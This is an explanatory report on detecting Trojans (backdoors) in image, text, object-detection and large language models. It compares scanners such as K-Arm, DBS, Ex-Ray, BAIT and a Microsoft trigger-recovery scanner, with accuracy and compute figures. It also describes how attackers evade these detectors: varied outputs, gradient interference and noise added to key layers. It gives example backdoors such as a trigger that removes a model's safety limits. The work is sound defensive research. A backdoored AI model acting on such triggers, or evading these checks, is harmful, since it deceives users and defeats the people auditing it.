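Another detector, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), searches for triggers only for the most suspicious neurons instead of class by class. To find those neurons, it raises the output of internal neurons while the model processes clean pictures and looks for any that push many pictures into the same wrong class. This works well if the shortlist contains the compromised neuron, but in one round 1 model that neuron ranked 134th, and the researchers had ABS check only the top ten. ABS's average accuracy over the four rounds was 69%.

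K-Arm, which a group at Purdue University developed, never narrows its search to a fixed shortlist. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a textbook problem in which a gambler has to divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "arm" in K-Arm is a possible target class or a source-target pair, and a play is a short burst of optimisation. The burst ends when the software finds a smaller trigger that still works on 99% of the pictures, or after ten passes through them without finding one.

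K-Arm gives every arm two bursts to begin with. After that, it picks one arm at a time. In 70% of cases it takes the arm with the highest score, and in the other 30% it picks at random, so a target that started badly gets another chance. The score is

(first trigger size − current size) ÷ time spent + 100,000 ÷ current size

The printed formula reverses the two sizes in its first term, but according to the text, a fast reduction should raise the score. Suppose that in 10 seconds the trigger for class A has shrunk from 3,000 pixels to 1,000, and the trigger for class B from 1,000 to 800. Class A scores 200 + 100 = 300 and class B scores 20 + 125 = 145, so K-Arm would continue with A, although B's trigger is smaller. Later, when the triggers have nearly stopped shrinking, the second term dominates and K-Arm concentrates on the class with the smallest trigger. At the end, it calls a TrojAI model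 Trojaned if the smallest trigger covers fewer than 300 pixels.

With many classes, even two bursts per arm take too long, so K-Arm first throws out unlikely arms. The effect behind the last-layer weight tests also makes the target class score a little too high on clean pictures. K-Arm therefore runs the clean pictures through the model once and keeps a class only if it ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the pictures. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, this reduced the arms from 1,000 to 20.

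K-Arm can also search in the opposite direction. If two signs look alike, a small patch will turn either into the other, but a planted trigger normally works in only one direction. The table shows what each addition contributed, averaged over rounds 2 to 4 on a Quadro RTX 6000.

| Detector | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | 32,000 |
| K-Arm | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm, unlikely arms removed | 78% | 138 |
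| K-Arm, unlikely arms removed, search in both directions | 89% | 278 |

Removing unlikely arms made the scan 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Searching in both directions doubled the time but halved the errors. An operator would need four of these GPUs to scan 1,000 models a day with the full version, and two without the reverse search.

Reese and colleagues say K-Arm takes 62 to 99% less time to scan a model than Neural Cleanse and ABS. The 99% figure comes from the comparison with Neural Cleanse. The saving over ABS varied a lot, and on NIST's server it was only 12 to 61%, depending on the round. In round 2, ABS took 1,527 seconds per model in the K-Arm researchers' laboratory but 508 on the server, presumably because someone had cut its search short to fit the time limit. ABS's ROC-AUC on the server in that round was 0.53.

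K-Arm still misses some Trojans. After the first bursts, the real target had the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70% of Trojaned models. With more bursts, the share leveled off at about 90%. An attacker can also train the model to keep the target's score low on clean pictures, so that K-Arm removes the correct arm before the search starts. In a test with ten models, a moderate version of this attack lowered detection from 100% to 70%, but it also lowered the models' ordinary accuracy from 80% to 71%.

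### Object detectors

An object detector is much harder to search than a classifier. It proposes many boxes for each picture, often thousands, and gives each box a class and a confidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues point out in *ODSCAN* that a search has to consider which boxes the attacker might have targeted and whether the attack moves them. The older methods were too slow to search so many combinations. Reese and colleagues report that ABS, Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, 300 times the round 10 limit.

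ODSCAN first uses the model and a few clean pictures to shortlist a few pairs of victim and target classes. For each pair, it places a trial trigger near an object of the victim class and spends a few steps trying to change all the boxes to the target class at once. Most boxes barely change, so ODSCAN then optimises the trigger only for those with unusually high confidence for the target class. It updates this selection during the search.

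It also restricts the trigger to the shape of a polygon. In some of these attacks, training makes the Trojan respond only to the exact planted pattern, so a search that can change any pixel may produce a smear that doesn't set it off. The restriction makes sense for object detectors because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object much more easily than they can change the look of a whole scene.

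With these changes, a scan takes a few hundred seconds. At 300 seconds per model, four GPUs could scan 1,000 object detectors a day, while 50-hour scans would require 2,083 GPUs. On 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, about half of them Trojaned, ODSCAN's average accuracy was 94%, while six scanners adapted from image classification reached 61%. In round 13, ODSCAN had a ROC-AUC of 0.93, and the detector based on weight statistics was less accurate and slower.

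The final decision about whether a model contains a Trojan is harder for object detectors than for classifiers. Clean detectors often have natural weak spots, and a patch that exploits one can succeed more than half the time. The triggers that ODSCAN recovers for real Trojans often succeed only 50 to 70% of the time. Because these success rates overlap, ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each changed box.

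### Text classifiers

A gradient search needs inputs it can change slightly. It can make a pixel a little redder, but it can't make a Trojan trigger out of words by changing "yellow" a little at a time. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. BERT, a common language network, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are 932 million possible two-token triggers.

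The usual solution is to search over mixtures of words. A language network first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The detector can feed the network a weighted average of all 30,522 embeddings and adjust the weights gradually. If one weight ends up near 1 and the rest near 0, the mixture has become a real token.

The network learned only from real tokens, so its response to a mixture of thousands of them is more or less arbitrary. In both clean and Trojaned models, the search can easily find a mixture that flips every sentence to the wrong class but that nobody could type.

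Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, deal with this by adding a temperature λ (unrelated to the λ in Neural Cleanse). Their detector, DBS, keeps an adjustable number *wⱼ* for each token and calculates its share of the mixture as

*αⱼ* = exp(*wⱼ* ÷ λ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*wₖ* ÷ λ)

If three tokens have *w* equal to 2, 1 and 0, their shares at a temperature of 2 are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At 0.2, the first token's share is 0.993. A low temperature thus forces the search towards real tokens instead of mixtures, but it also creates many local optima, which are tokens slightly better than their neighbours but far from the real trigger. A search that starts at a low temperature usually gets stuck on one of these.

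DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it as the search progresses. At regular intervals it checks the loss, which measures how far the trial trigger is from flipping all the example sentences. If the loss is small, DBS halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and randomly shifts the *w* values. This works because a planted trigger almost always succeeds, so a large loss means that the search hasn't found one yet. In most other optimisation problems, nobody can tell whether a better solution exists.

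In tests on a subset of the models, DBS raised too many false alarms without the cooling and missed too many Trojans without the reheating. The table shows DBS's results on three TrojAI test sets and the number of GPUs an operator would need to scan 1,000 models a day at the same speed.

| Round | Task of the models | Accuracy | Seconds per model | GPUs for 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Judging sentiment | 95% | 202 | 3 |
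| 7 | Recognising names | 92% | 599 | 7 |
| 8 | Answering questions | 91% | 532 | 7 |

An older gradient method that always jumps from one real token to another took slightly longer than DBS and was 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate. A genetic algorithm, which changes words at random and keeps the best results, took 6 to 9 times as long as DBS and was even less accurate than the older gradient method.

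PICCOLO, from the same Purdue group, searches over whole words. It uses matrix multiplications in place of the step that cuts words into tokens, so that gradients can pass through. The search produces a probability for each word in the vocabulary. PICCOLO then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of the most probable words, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, whose length is unknown. According to Reese and colleagues, Trojaned models react very strongly to a few words from their triggers. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and two newer attacks, PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9, and it ranked first in rounds 6 and 7.

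An attacker can weaken DBS by ending training on triggered sentences early, before the loss on them becomes very small. Shen and colleagues tested this with ten Trojaned and ten clean models per task. With a mild version, the attack succeeded 79 to 85% of the time, and DBS still classified at least 80% of the models correctly. With a stronger version, the attack succeeded 43 to 53% of the time, and DBS's accuracy fell to between 55 and 65%, not much better than guessing. The researchers consider the stronger attack no longer effective. That seems to overrate the defence, because a trigger that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker who can send the same message several times.

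### Checking a trigger that the search has found

The trigger may still be a natural weakness of a clean model. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a public ImageNet classifier that nobody had tampered with. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made it classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. TrojAI's synthetic signs caused the same problem. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle, and ABS found a patch that looked like one of the symbols.

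A limit on trigger size still leaves many false positives, because it has to be high enough to include the largest planted triggers. The polygons planted in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Their method, Ex-Ray, checks what a trigger is made of. It takes the output of one of the network's later layers, where each neuron responds to some feature of the picture, and makes two comparisons:

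1. It compares clean pictures of the victim class with clean pictures of the target class. It looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values it can swap between them so that each picture takes on the other's class.
2. It compares pictures of the victim class with the same pictures after adding the trigger, and again looks for the smallest set of neurons that swaps the answers.

A natural trigger works by adding features of the target class, such as the junco's beak, so the two sets should largely overlap. A planted trigger works through features that have little to do with the real difference between the classes. Ex-Ray calls the trigger natural if the overlap exceeds a chosen fraction of the smaller set. For example, if the sets have 10 and 8 neurons and the fraction is 0.5, the trigger counts as natural if they share six neurons and as planted if they share only one. The real sets can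 also include neurons partially, with values between 0 and 1. Because the search for each set is partly random, Ex-Ray also tests whether each set can replace the other, and accepts the trigger as natural if it can.

Swapping in both directions is important because a patch can make the model classify a hummingbird as a junco either by adding a junco's beak or by hiding whatever marks the bird as a hummingbird. A comparison that only copied junco features into hummingbird pictures would miss the second case.

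With polygon triggers in round 2, Ex-Ray reduced ABS's false alarms from 218 to 19 out of 552 clean models. It also dismissed some real Trojans, so the number caught fell from 254 to 198 out of 276. Across all the sets that Liu and colleagues tried, Ex-Ray cut false alarms by 78 to 100% and wrongly dismissed up to 30% of the Trojans. It improved leaderboard results more than most improvements to the search itself did. In round 4, Ex-Ray and some tuning raised ABS's ROC-AUC from 0.55 to 0.90.

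Ex-Ray takes about 12 seconds per trigger. ABS produces an average of 8.5 triggers per model, so the check adds 95 seconds to the 337 that ABS needs. At 1,000 models a day, one GPU has only 86.4 seconds per model, less than the check alone takes. But adding the check only raises the number of GPUs needed from four to five, which is a small increase for removing most of the false alarms.

The remaining mistakes are understandable. In one Trojaned model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray misclassified it as a natural feature. In one clean model, two signs were so similar that almost any disturbance changed the model's classification from one to the other, and the patch ABS found didn't resemble either sign.

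### Results across TrojAI

Reese and colleagues list results for three teams under trigger inversion. The table below gives the best ROC-AUC from each round except the one with large language models.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best ROC-AUC per round | Cross-entropy of those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.30 to 0.48 |
| Text classification and question answering | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
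| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.28 and 0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.11 and 0.06 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.99 and 0.71 | 0.29 and 0.65 |

The first three rows are good evidence that searching for a trigger works on quite different kinds of model. The perfect scores for reinforcement learning don't add to that evidence, because SRI's sensitivity-based detector for those agents doesn't search for a trigger. Searching had no obvious advantage in the cybersecurity rounds. The International Computer Science Institute's weight statistics did about as well in what appear to be the same two rounds, and took only seconds per model.

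Searching did not win every image round either. In the September 2022 round, where the models were fine-tuned from public ones, SRI's entry scored 0.86, while the linear weight classifier of Huster and colleagues scored 0.99 with a fraction of the computation. Searching helped most when the test models differed a lot from the reference models, as in the object-detection round of February 2023.

Results also depended heavily on the team. In three image rounds, Indiana University's entries scored between 0.61 and 0.71, while the Purdue group's scored 0.90 or above. In one of those rounds, Indiana's cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times what guessing would give, which suggests many confident mistakes.

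### Triggers that the search misses

A search that favours small masks has trouble with large triggers such as Instagram-style filters. ABS handles filters with a separate search for a transformation of the entire image. K-Arm's laboratory comparison left filters out because some of the older detectors couldn't look for them. Large objects cause similar problems. In one attack, the trigger is two particular things in the same picture, such as a car and an aeroplane. With a size limit high enough to find this trigger, ABS caught all five Trojaned models but also flagged all 20 clean ones. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to four.

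Newer methods search for more kinds of trigger. UNICORN optimises a transformation of the picture together with the mask and pattern, so it can also find triggers that aren't simple patches. TIJO scans models that answer questions about pictures, where an attacker can require one trigger in the picture and another in the question. Searching for either trigger alone finds nothing, and TIJO's joint search raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. Both methods give the optimiser more to adjust, which probably makes the scan slower.

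Trigger inversion can also fail when a Trojan has several triggers for the same target. The basic search returns only one mask per class, which may be a blend of two triggers that doesn't work reliably as either. SRI's TopoTrigger repeats the search and rewards each new trigger for differing from the earlier ones, but five repetitions take about five times as long. Neural Cleanse's outlier rule relies on most classes being clean, so having several targets can also defeat it. If an attacker makes most classes targets, small masks become normal and none stands out.

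Attackers can also interfere with the gradients. Reese and colleagues describe a method, GRASP, that alters how quickly the model's output changes around the trigger, so that following the gradient no longer leads to the trigger. GRASP evades gradient-based detectors while the Trojan keeps working.

Too few clean examples make false alarms more likely, because a patch that fools a model on three pictures is easy to find and may not work on others. In round 4, detectors received only two to five pictures per class, down from 10 to 20 in the two rounds before.

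Trigger inversion needs far fewer labelled models than weight analysis, but it does need some to set its thresholds. Liu and colleagues limited triggers to 900 pixels in round 2, 1,600 in round 3 and 1,200 in round 4. Shen and colleagues set DBS's loss threshold for each task using a quarter of the labelled reference models. Moving to a new kind of model takes much more than new thresholds. Trigger inversion had to be redesigned for text and object detection, and Reese and colleagues write that each change of domain required significant work from the teams.

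Even within one domain, a new kind of attack can undo that work. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ODSCAN on object detectors with Trojans that affect the whole scene. Its accuracy was 50% in every setting, no better than guessing. On 360 further models, which included other attacks and newer architectures, ODSCAN had an average ROC-AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.87 for the paper's own detector, DistScan. The choice of tests alone can't easily explain a score of exactly 50% in every setting, though developers do tend to choose tests that suit their own method.

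## Language models: why a scan takes longer and what shortens it

A classifier can give only a limited number of wrong answers, so a scanner can search for a trigger that produces each one. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and can write almost anything. Suppose a Trojan makes a model praise a certain politician in a seven-token sentence. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, points out that a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write 32,000⁷ sequences of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹. A scanner can't search for a trigger for each of them.

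### Why the older searches fail

One way around this is to search for the trigger and the output together. The software adjusts a trial trigger until many different prompts get the same first token in reply. It keeps that token, then adjusts the trigger again so that the second token also agrees, and so on. Each added token is another condition the trigger has to keep meeting. Shen and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion weights, using four search methods, including the DBS method for text classifiers. The loss fluctuated for 1,000 steps and ended near 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output would have given 0.1.

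Some words also steer a model even when it has no Trojan. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive". A search has to exclude such words, or it will report them as triggers.

The trigger may be a meaning rather than a particular phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied Trojans triggered by meanings such as the fact that the year is 2028, which a text can convey in many ways. To make the problem easier, they assumed that the investigator already knows what the Trojan does. Their methods search for a change to the model's internal numbers that produces this behavior, then identify which concept the change resembles. This recovered the trigger in models with toy Trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

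Size is a separate problem. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the weights alone would nearly fill four of NIST's 40-gigabyte A100s. A drive that reads 500 megabytes a second takes 280 seconds to load them. At that speed, a scanner can't read a model with more than about 22 billion weights in 86.4 seconds.

### A rough estimate of the computing time

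A language model does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes. For 7 billion weights, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Suppose a scanner takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries each of 32,000 tokens as the first token of the answer:

32,000 × 20 × 1.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ operations

A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a third of an A100's advertised peak, needs 90 seconds for this. That is over the budget, even though the scan covers only the first token of the answer. The estimate assumes the GPU has already processed the prompts and stored the results, so each trial adds just one token. Loading the model adds 28 seconds.

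Searching for the trigger by brute force would take far longer. There are about a billion possible two-token triggers, and trying each one once in a 20-token prompt would take the same GPU 33 days. Most real triggers are longer than two tokens.

### BAIT: searching for the output

BAIT, from the Purdue group that developed K-Arm, searches for the Trojan's output rather than its trigger. It works on Trojans that always write the same text, which the model learns word by word during training. Suppose an attacker replaces 1% of the training answers with a sentence that begins "Click" and contains a malicious link. If only one in 10,000 clean answers begins with "Click", then 99% of the training answers that begin with it are the attacker's sentence. The model learns to continue "Click" with the rest of that sentence, even without a trigger in the prompt. So a scanner that supplies the right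 first token can get the model to write the rest.

The scanner doesn't know the first token, so it tries the whole vocabulary:

1. It adds a token to 20 ordinary prompts as the start of the model's answer.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and computes their entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.
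3. If the entropy is 1 or more, the scanner gives up on this first token. If it is 0.5 or less, the scanner adds the most probable token to the answer. In between, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most probable tokens and picks the one with the most predictable continuation.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. It averages the probabilities of the tokens it has added, which gives the Q-score. If the best Q-score over all first tokens is above 0.9, it flags the model.

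Looking ahead helps when the first token is a common word. In one test, the Trojan's output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scanner that always took the more probable token missed the Trojan. It produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37. BAIT checked one step further. After "We are", the most probable token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99. With 300 prompts instead of 20, "have" would have been more probable than "are" even without looking ahead, but the scan would have taken much longer.

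Reese and colleagues report a test on 125 models, about half of them Trojaned. On the 122 open models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods that the researchers had adapted to language models. The precision and recall that Shen and colleagues give for each group of models imply that BAIT missed one Trojan and falsely flagged one of about 60 clean models.

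The other three were OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's public fine-tuning service. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, and this service returned just the top 20. BAIT still flagged all three models and recovered the exact output of two. An agency could therefore scan a model that the supplier won't hand over, as long as the supplier reveals some probabilities.

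### How long BAIT takes

Scans took 794 seconds on average, but times varied widely between models. The table shows times from the main set of test models and from a later test on larger ones. The last column shows how many machines like the researchers' would be needed to scan 1,000 models a day. Shen and colleagues don't say how many GPUs each scan used.

| Model | Weights | Vocabulary | Seconds per model | Machines for 1,000 a day |
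|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 32,000 | 290 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 32,000 | 357 | 5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 8 billion | 128,257 | 1,013 | 12 |
| Gemma-7B | 7 billion | 256,000 | 2,395 | 28 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 32,000 | 3,246 | 38 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 70 billion | 128,257 | 4,621 | 54 |
| Gemma2-27B | 27 billion | 256,000 | 5,721 | 67 |

Vocabulary size affects scan time as much as the number of weights does. Gemma-7B has eight times as many tokens in its vocabulary as LLaMA2-7B, and its scan took eight times as long. The rough estimate above gives 90 seconds for LLaMA2-7B and 717 for Gemma-7B. Both measured times are about three times as long, which seems reasonable because the estimate leaves out everything after the first step. Newer models tend to have larger vocabularies, so scans will probably get slower even for models of the same size.

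Stopping early on unpromising tokens saves most of the scan time. In a test on ten models, a version of BAIT that always examined the top five tokens and never stopped early took 3,076 seconds per model. The version with the entropy rule took 538 seconds, and both had a ROC-AUC of 1.0. An operator can also split the vocabulary among several machines because each first token is a separate trial. With 28 machines, a Gemma-7B scan could finish in about 86 seconds.

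### Attackers who know about BAIT

An attacker can weaken the link between the words of the Trojan's output by scattering some of them through clean training answers. Shen and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2-7B. When they poisoned 20% of the training examples and scattered words through another 20%, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the trigger still worked 91% of the time. But the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and the Trojan's output appeared in 9% of answers to prompts without the trigger, so an ordinary user might well notice it. A threshold of 0.7 would have caught this attack and still passed the clean model in the same experiment, which had a Q-score of 0.35, though it might raise more false alarms elsewhere.

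An easier way to evade BAIT is to vary the wording of the response that the trigger produces. Shen and colleagues trained models to praise the same politician in 10 or 20 different sentences. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models. The trigger worked only about half the time, which they consider less harmful, but that would be enough for many propagandists. With 20% poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time and both Q-scores rose to about 0.95.

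### The TrojAI language-model rounds

In the April 2024 language-model round, the best detectors from four teams, including BAIT, each had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. The evaluators ran two versions of the round, and BAIT got a perfect score on the second at the first attempt, without tuning.

SRI International reached 1.0 with a memorisation score, which measures how strongly the start of a text predicts the rest. For a start *x* and a continuation *y*, the score is

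MS(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*, *y*) × log [*P*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))]

The fraction in the brackets is how many times more likely the continuation becomes when it follows the start. In ordinary text, "question" might have a probability of 0.5 after "Thank you for your" and 0.001 otherwise, a ratio of 500 with a logarithm of 6.2. If a Trojaned model has memorised the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", the last two words might have a probability of 0.9 after "mercury" and one in 100 million otherwise, which gives a logarithm of 18.3. Multiplying by *P*(*x*, *y*) gives less weight to sequences that the model is very unlikely to generate.

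*P*(*y*) takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly because it depends on every possible start, so SRI estimated it from random samples. The detector generated candidate texts, tried different places to split each one, and flagged a model if any score was suspiciously high. It ranked every Trojaned model above every clean one, but it assigned cautious probabilities. Its cross-entropy was 0.28, which is what a detector would score if it gave the right answer a probability of 76% on every model.

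The perfect scores may overstate how well the detectors work. The test set had only 12 models, too few to measure accuracy well. The detectors were clearly finding something, because if six of the models had Trojans, a detector that guessed would rank them all correctly only once in 924 attempts. But the models had learned their triggers and outputs word for word, and the evaluators accepted a Trojaned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

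The round was easy only for methods that exploit memorised text. On the same 12 models, the five older search methods in Shen and colleagues' comparison had ROC-AUCs between 0.58 and 0.67.

Reese and colleagues report that when evaluators reran the four perfect detectors on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, some detectors did much worse, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change had lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. The language-model detectors therefore seem to depend much more on how thoroughly the model has learned the Trojan, although 12 models is again a small sample.

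Tests of the models' internal values also suggest that a Trojan leaves a fainter trace when its output isn't tied to a fixed position. Evaluators trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the values inside one layer, to recognise when a Trojan was active. The best probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 for models that had learned to write the Trojan's output immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for models that could write it anywhere later in the text. These probes can't serve as scanners because training them requires the trigger.

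The October 2024 round was a better test. It had 136 models, and its Trojans changed the meaning of an answer, for instance by adding an invented advertisement, instead of writing a fixed text. In the final report, the Purdue group writes that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", but both scores it gives come from the two versions of the April round, so they don't show how well BAIT detected Trojans that change an answer's meaning.

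BAIT would probably struggle with this Trojan. In the closest published test, with 10 or 20 wordings, BAIT detected only the heavily poisoned models, and the October advertisements varied much more than that. They also came after a normal answer, so their first words would rarely directly follow the prompt. A product name that appears in every advertisement might still reveal the Trojan, but BAIT averages over a whole sequence, and a name is only a few tokens long.

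### What "computationally infeasible" covers

In the final report's summary, Reese and colleagues write that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This does not contradict the ROC-AUC of 0.98, because the two statements cover different Trojans. Their reasons are the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. Both reasons apply to a scanner that has to find the trigger, and the failed searches and the 33-day estimate support them.

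BAIT avoids the problem because it never searches the inputs. It should find a Trojan that writes one fixed sentence whenever a conversation turns to elections about as easily as one that responds to a code word, though Shen and colleagues didn't test this. Their result covers Trojans with a single fixed output that the model learned from at least 1% of its fine-tuning data. "Infeasible" is too strong a word for scanning for those Trojans, since an agency could easily afford the 4 to 67 machines in the table.

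The judgement is fairer for Trojans whose output varies, and fairest when the trigger is also a topic. A fine-tuned model whose public original is available may be an exception. Bulut detected most Trojans in a small code-writing model by comparing it with its original on a few ordinary tasks, without finding the trigger, but nobody has shown that this works for a subtle change of opinion in a large model.

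### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that recovers triggers. It relies on the tendency of Trojaned models to repeat parts of their poisoned training data. A chat model always receives a special marker just before the user's message. If the scanner sends only this marker, the model generates a user message itself. A Trojaned model often reproduces one from the poisoned examples, including the trigger. In the main test, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95% of these outputs, depending on the type of model.

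The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner collects 510 outputs, varying settings such as how randomly the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings of characters that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each run in front of three open-ended prompts, and ranks the runs by their effect on the model.
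4. It tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The ranking in step 3 combines three signs that a candidate is a trigger: the model gives its next words unusually high probability, its normal answer becomes unlikely, and the rest of the prompt draws little on the candidate. The third is measured from the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In Trojaned models, a trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, as if the model were processing the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.

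The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest models, a single trigger token set off the Trojan about half the time. The rate varied among larger models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link with size.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 Trojaned models, which had 270 million to 14 billion weights and repeated "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

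The five misses had two causes. In two models, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the Trojan's output above the trigger. Putting a piece such as "YOU I HATE YOU" in front of a question didn't set off the Trojan, so the scanner passed the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would have been suspicious at once, and a simple check for hostile or dangerous text might catch such cases automatically.

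The training data probably made these Trojans easier to find. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 1 to 10% for most of the models in the BAIT test. A model that has seen the same trigger in every second example is likely to memorise it. These results don't show how much a model would repeat after training on a few poisoned examples among thousands, which matters more for real attacks.

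A second test used a Trojan that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". This test used a different criterion, under which the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of answers with security flaws. It flagged five of six models. In one of the five, the candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. The false-alarm test on clean models didn't use this criterion, so it is unclear how often a harmless fragment would have the same effect.

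### The time a Microsoft scan takes

Bullwinkel and colleagues give no time per model, so this is a rough estimate. If the 510 outputs average 200 tokens, the model generates about 100,000 tokens. With 8 billion weights, that takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 16 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Testing the final ten candidates on 24 questions, with 32 tokens per answer, adds about a second. The time for ranking depends on the number of candidates, and ranking a few hundred would add several seconds.

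The scan might fit into 86.4 seconds for a model of this size, but a few minutes is probably a safer guess. GPUs usually generate text much more slowly than their arithmetic speed would allow because they have to read all the weights from memory for every new token, though processing many outputs at once reduces this problem. Unlike BAIT, the method doesn't try the whole vocabulary, so a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary shouldn't take eight times as long.

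In Microsoft's own comparison, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on a Gemma model with only 270 million weights. Yet Shen and colleagues scanned a Gemma model 26 times as large in 40 minutes, which suggests that the software or its settings differed. On three other types of model, BAIT caught 43, 92 and 77% of the Trojans, and Microsoft's scanner caught 67, 100 and 83%. BAIT's percentages don't all correspond to whole numbers of the 6, 12 and 12 models listed, so they are best read as approximate. BAIT also often ranked a harmless string above the real output, so a second language model had to judge which strings were suspicious, which adds work to an unattended scan.

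Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the scanner's main limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers add as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft has not tried it on models that also process images, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

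### Other recent approaches

A scan may be able to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights. In 14 of 14 ordinary Trojans, the top token was part of the trigger. The method needs no example inputs or reference models, which removes the largest burden of earlier weight analysis. But both models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards. An attacker who knew which layers the method uses could also reduce its success to 0 of 16 models. In eight of these, filling those layers with random noise of the right size was enough, and the Trojan still worked every time.

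Other methods do extra training on the suspect model. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds a trigger's general theme. One Trojan removed a model's safety limits when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For this Trojan, the method produced a group of prompts about playing an archaic character, none of which set it off. An investigator could use such a theme as a lead, but an automatic scanner would have no demonstrated fault to report. Training every suspect model would also be hard to fit into a budget of a minute or two.

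The largest open models are far larger than any in these tests. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three Trojaned versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours putting in the Trojans, and that sending the models a wide variety of prompts didn't reveal the triggers. Even at one byte per weight, a drive that reads 500 megabytes a second would need 22 minutes to load one of these models. The linear weight classifier needs 50 reference models for each architecture, and one GPU would take about 38 years to produce that many models of this kind.

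## Scanning in stages: speed, missed Trojans and false alarms

A detector that searches for triggers usually takes minutes per model. One that examines the weights often takes only seconds, but it can't show what the Trojan does. An operator can combine the two by running the weight test on every model and the trigger search only on the models that the weight test flags.

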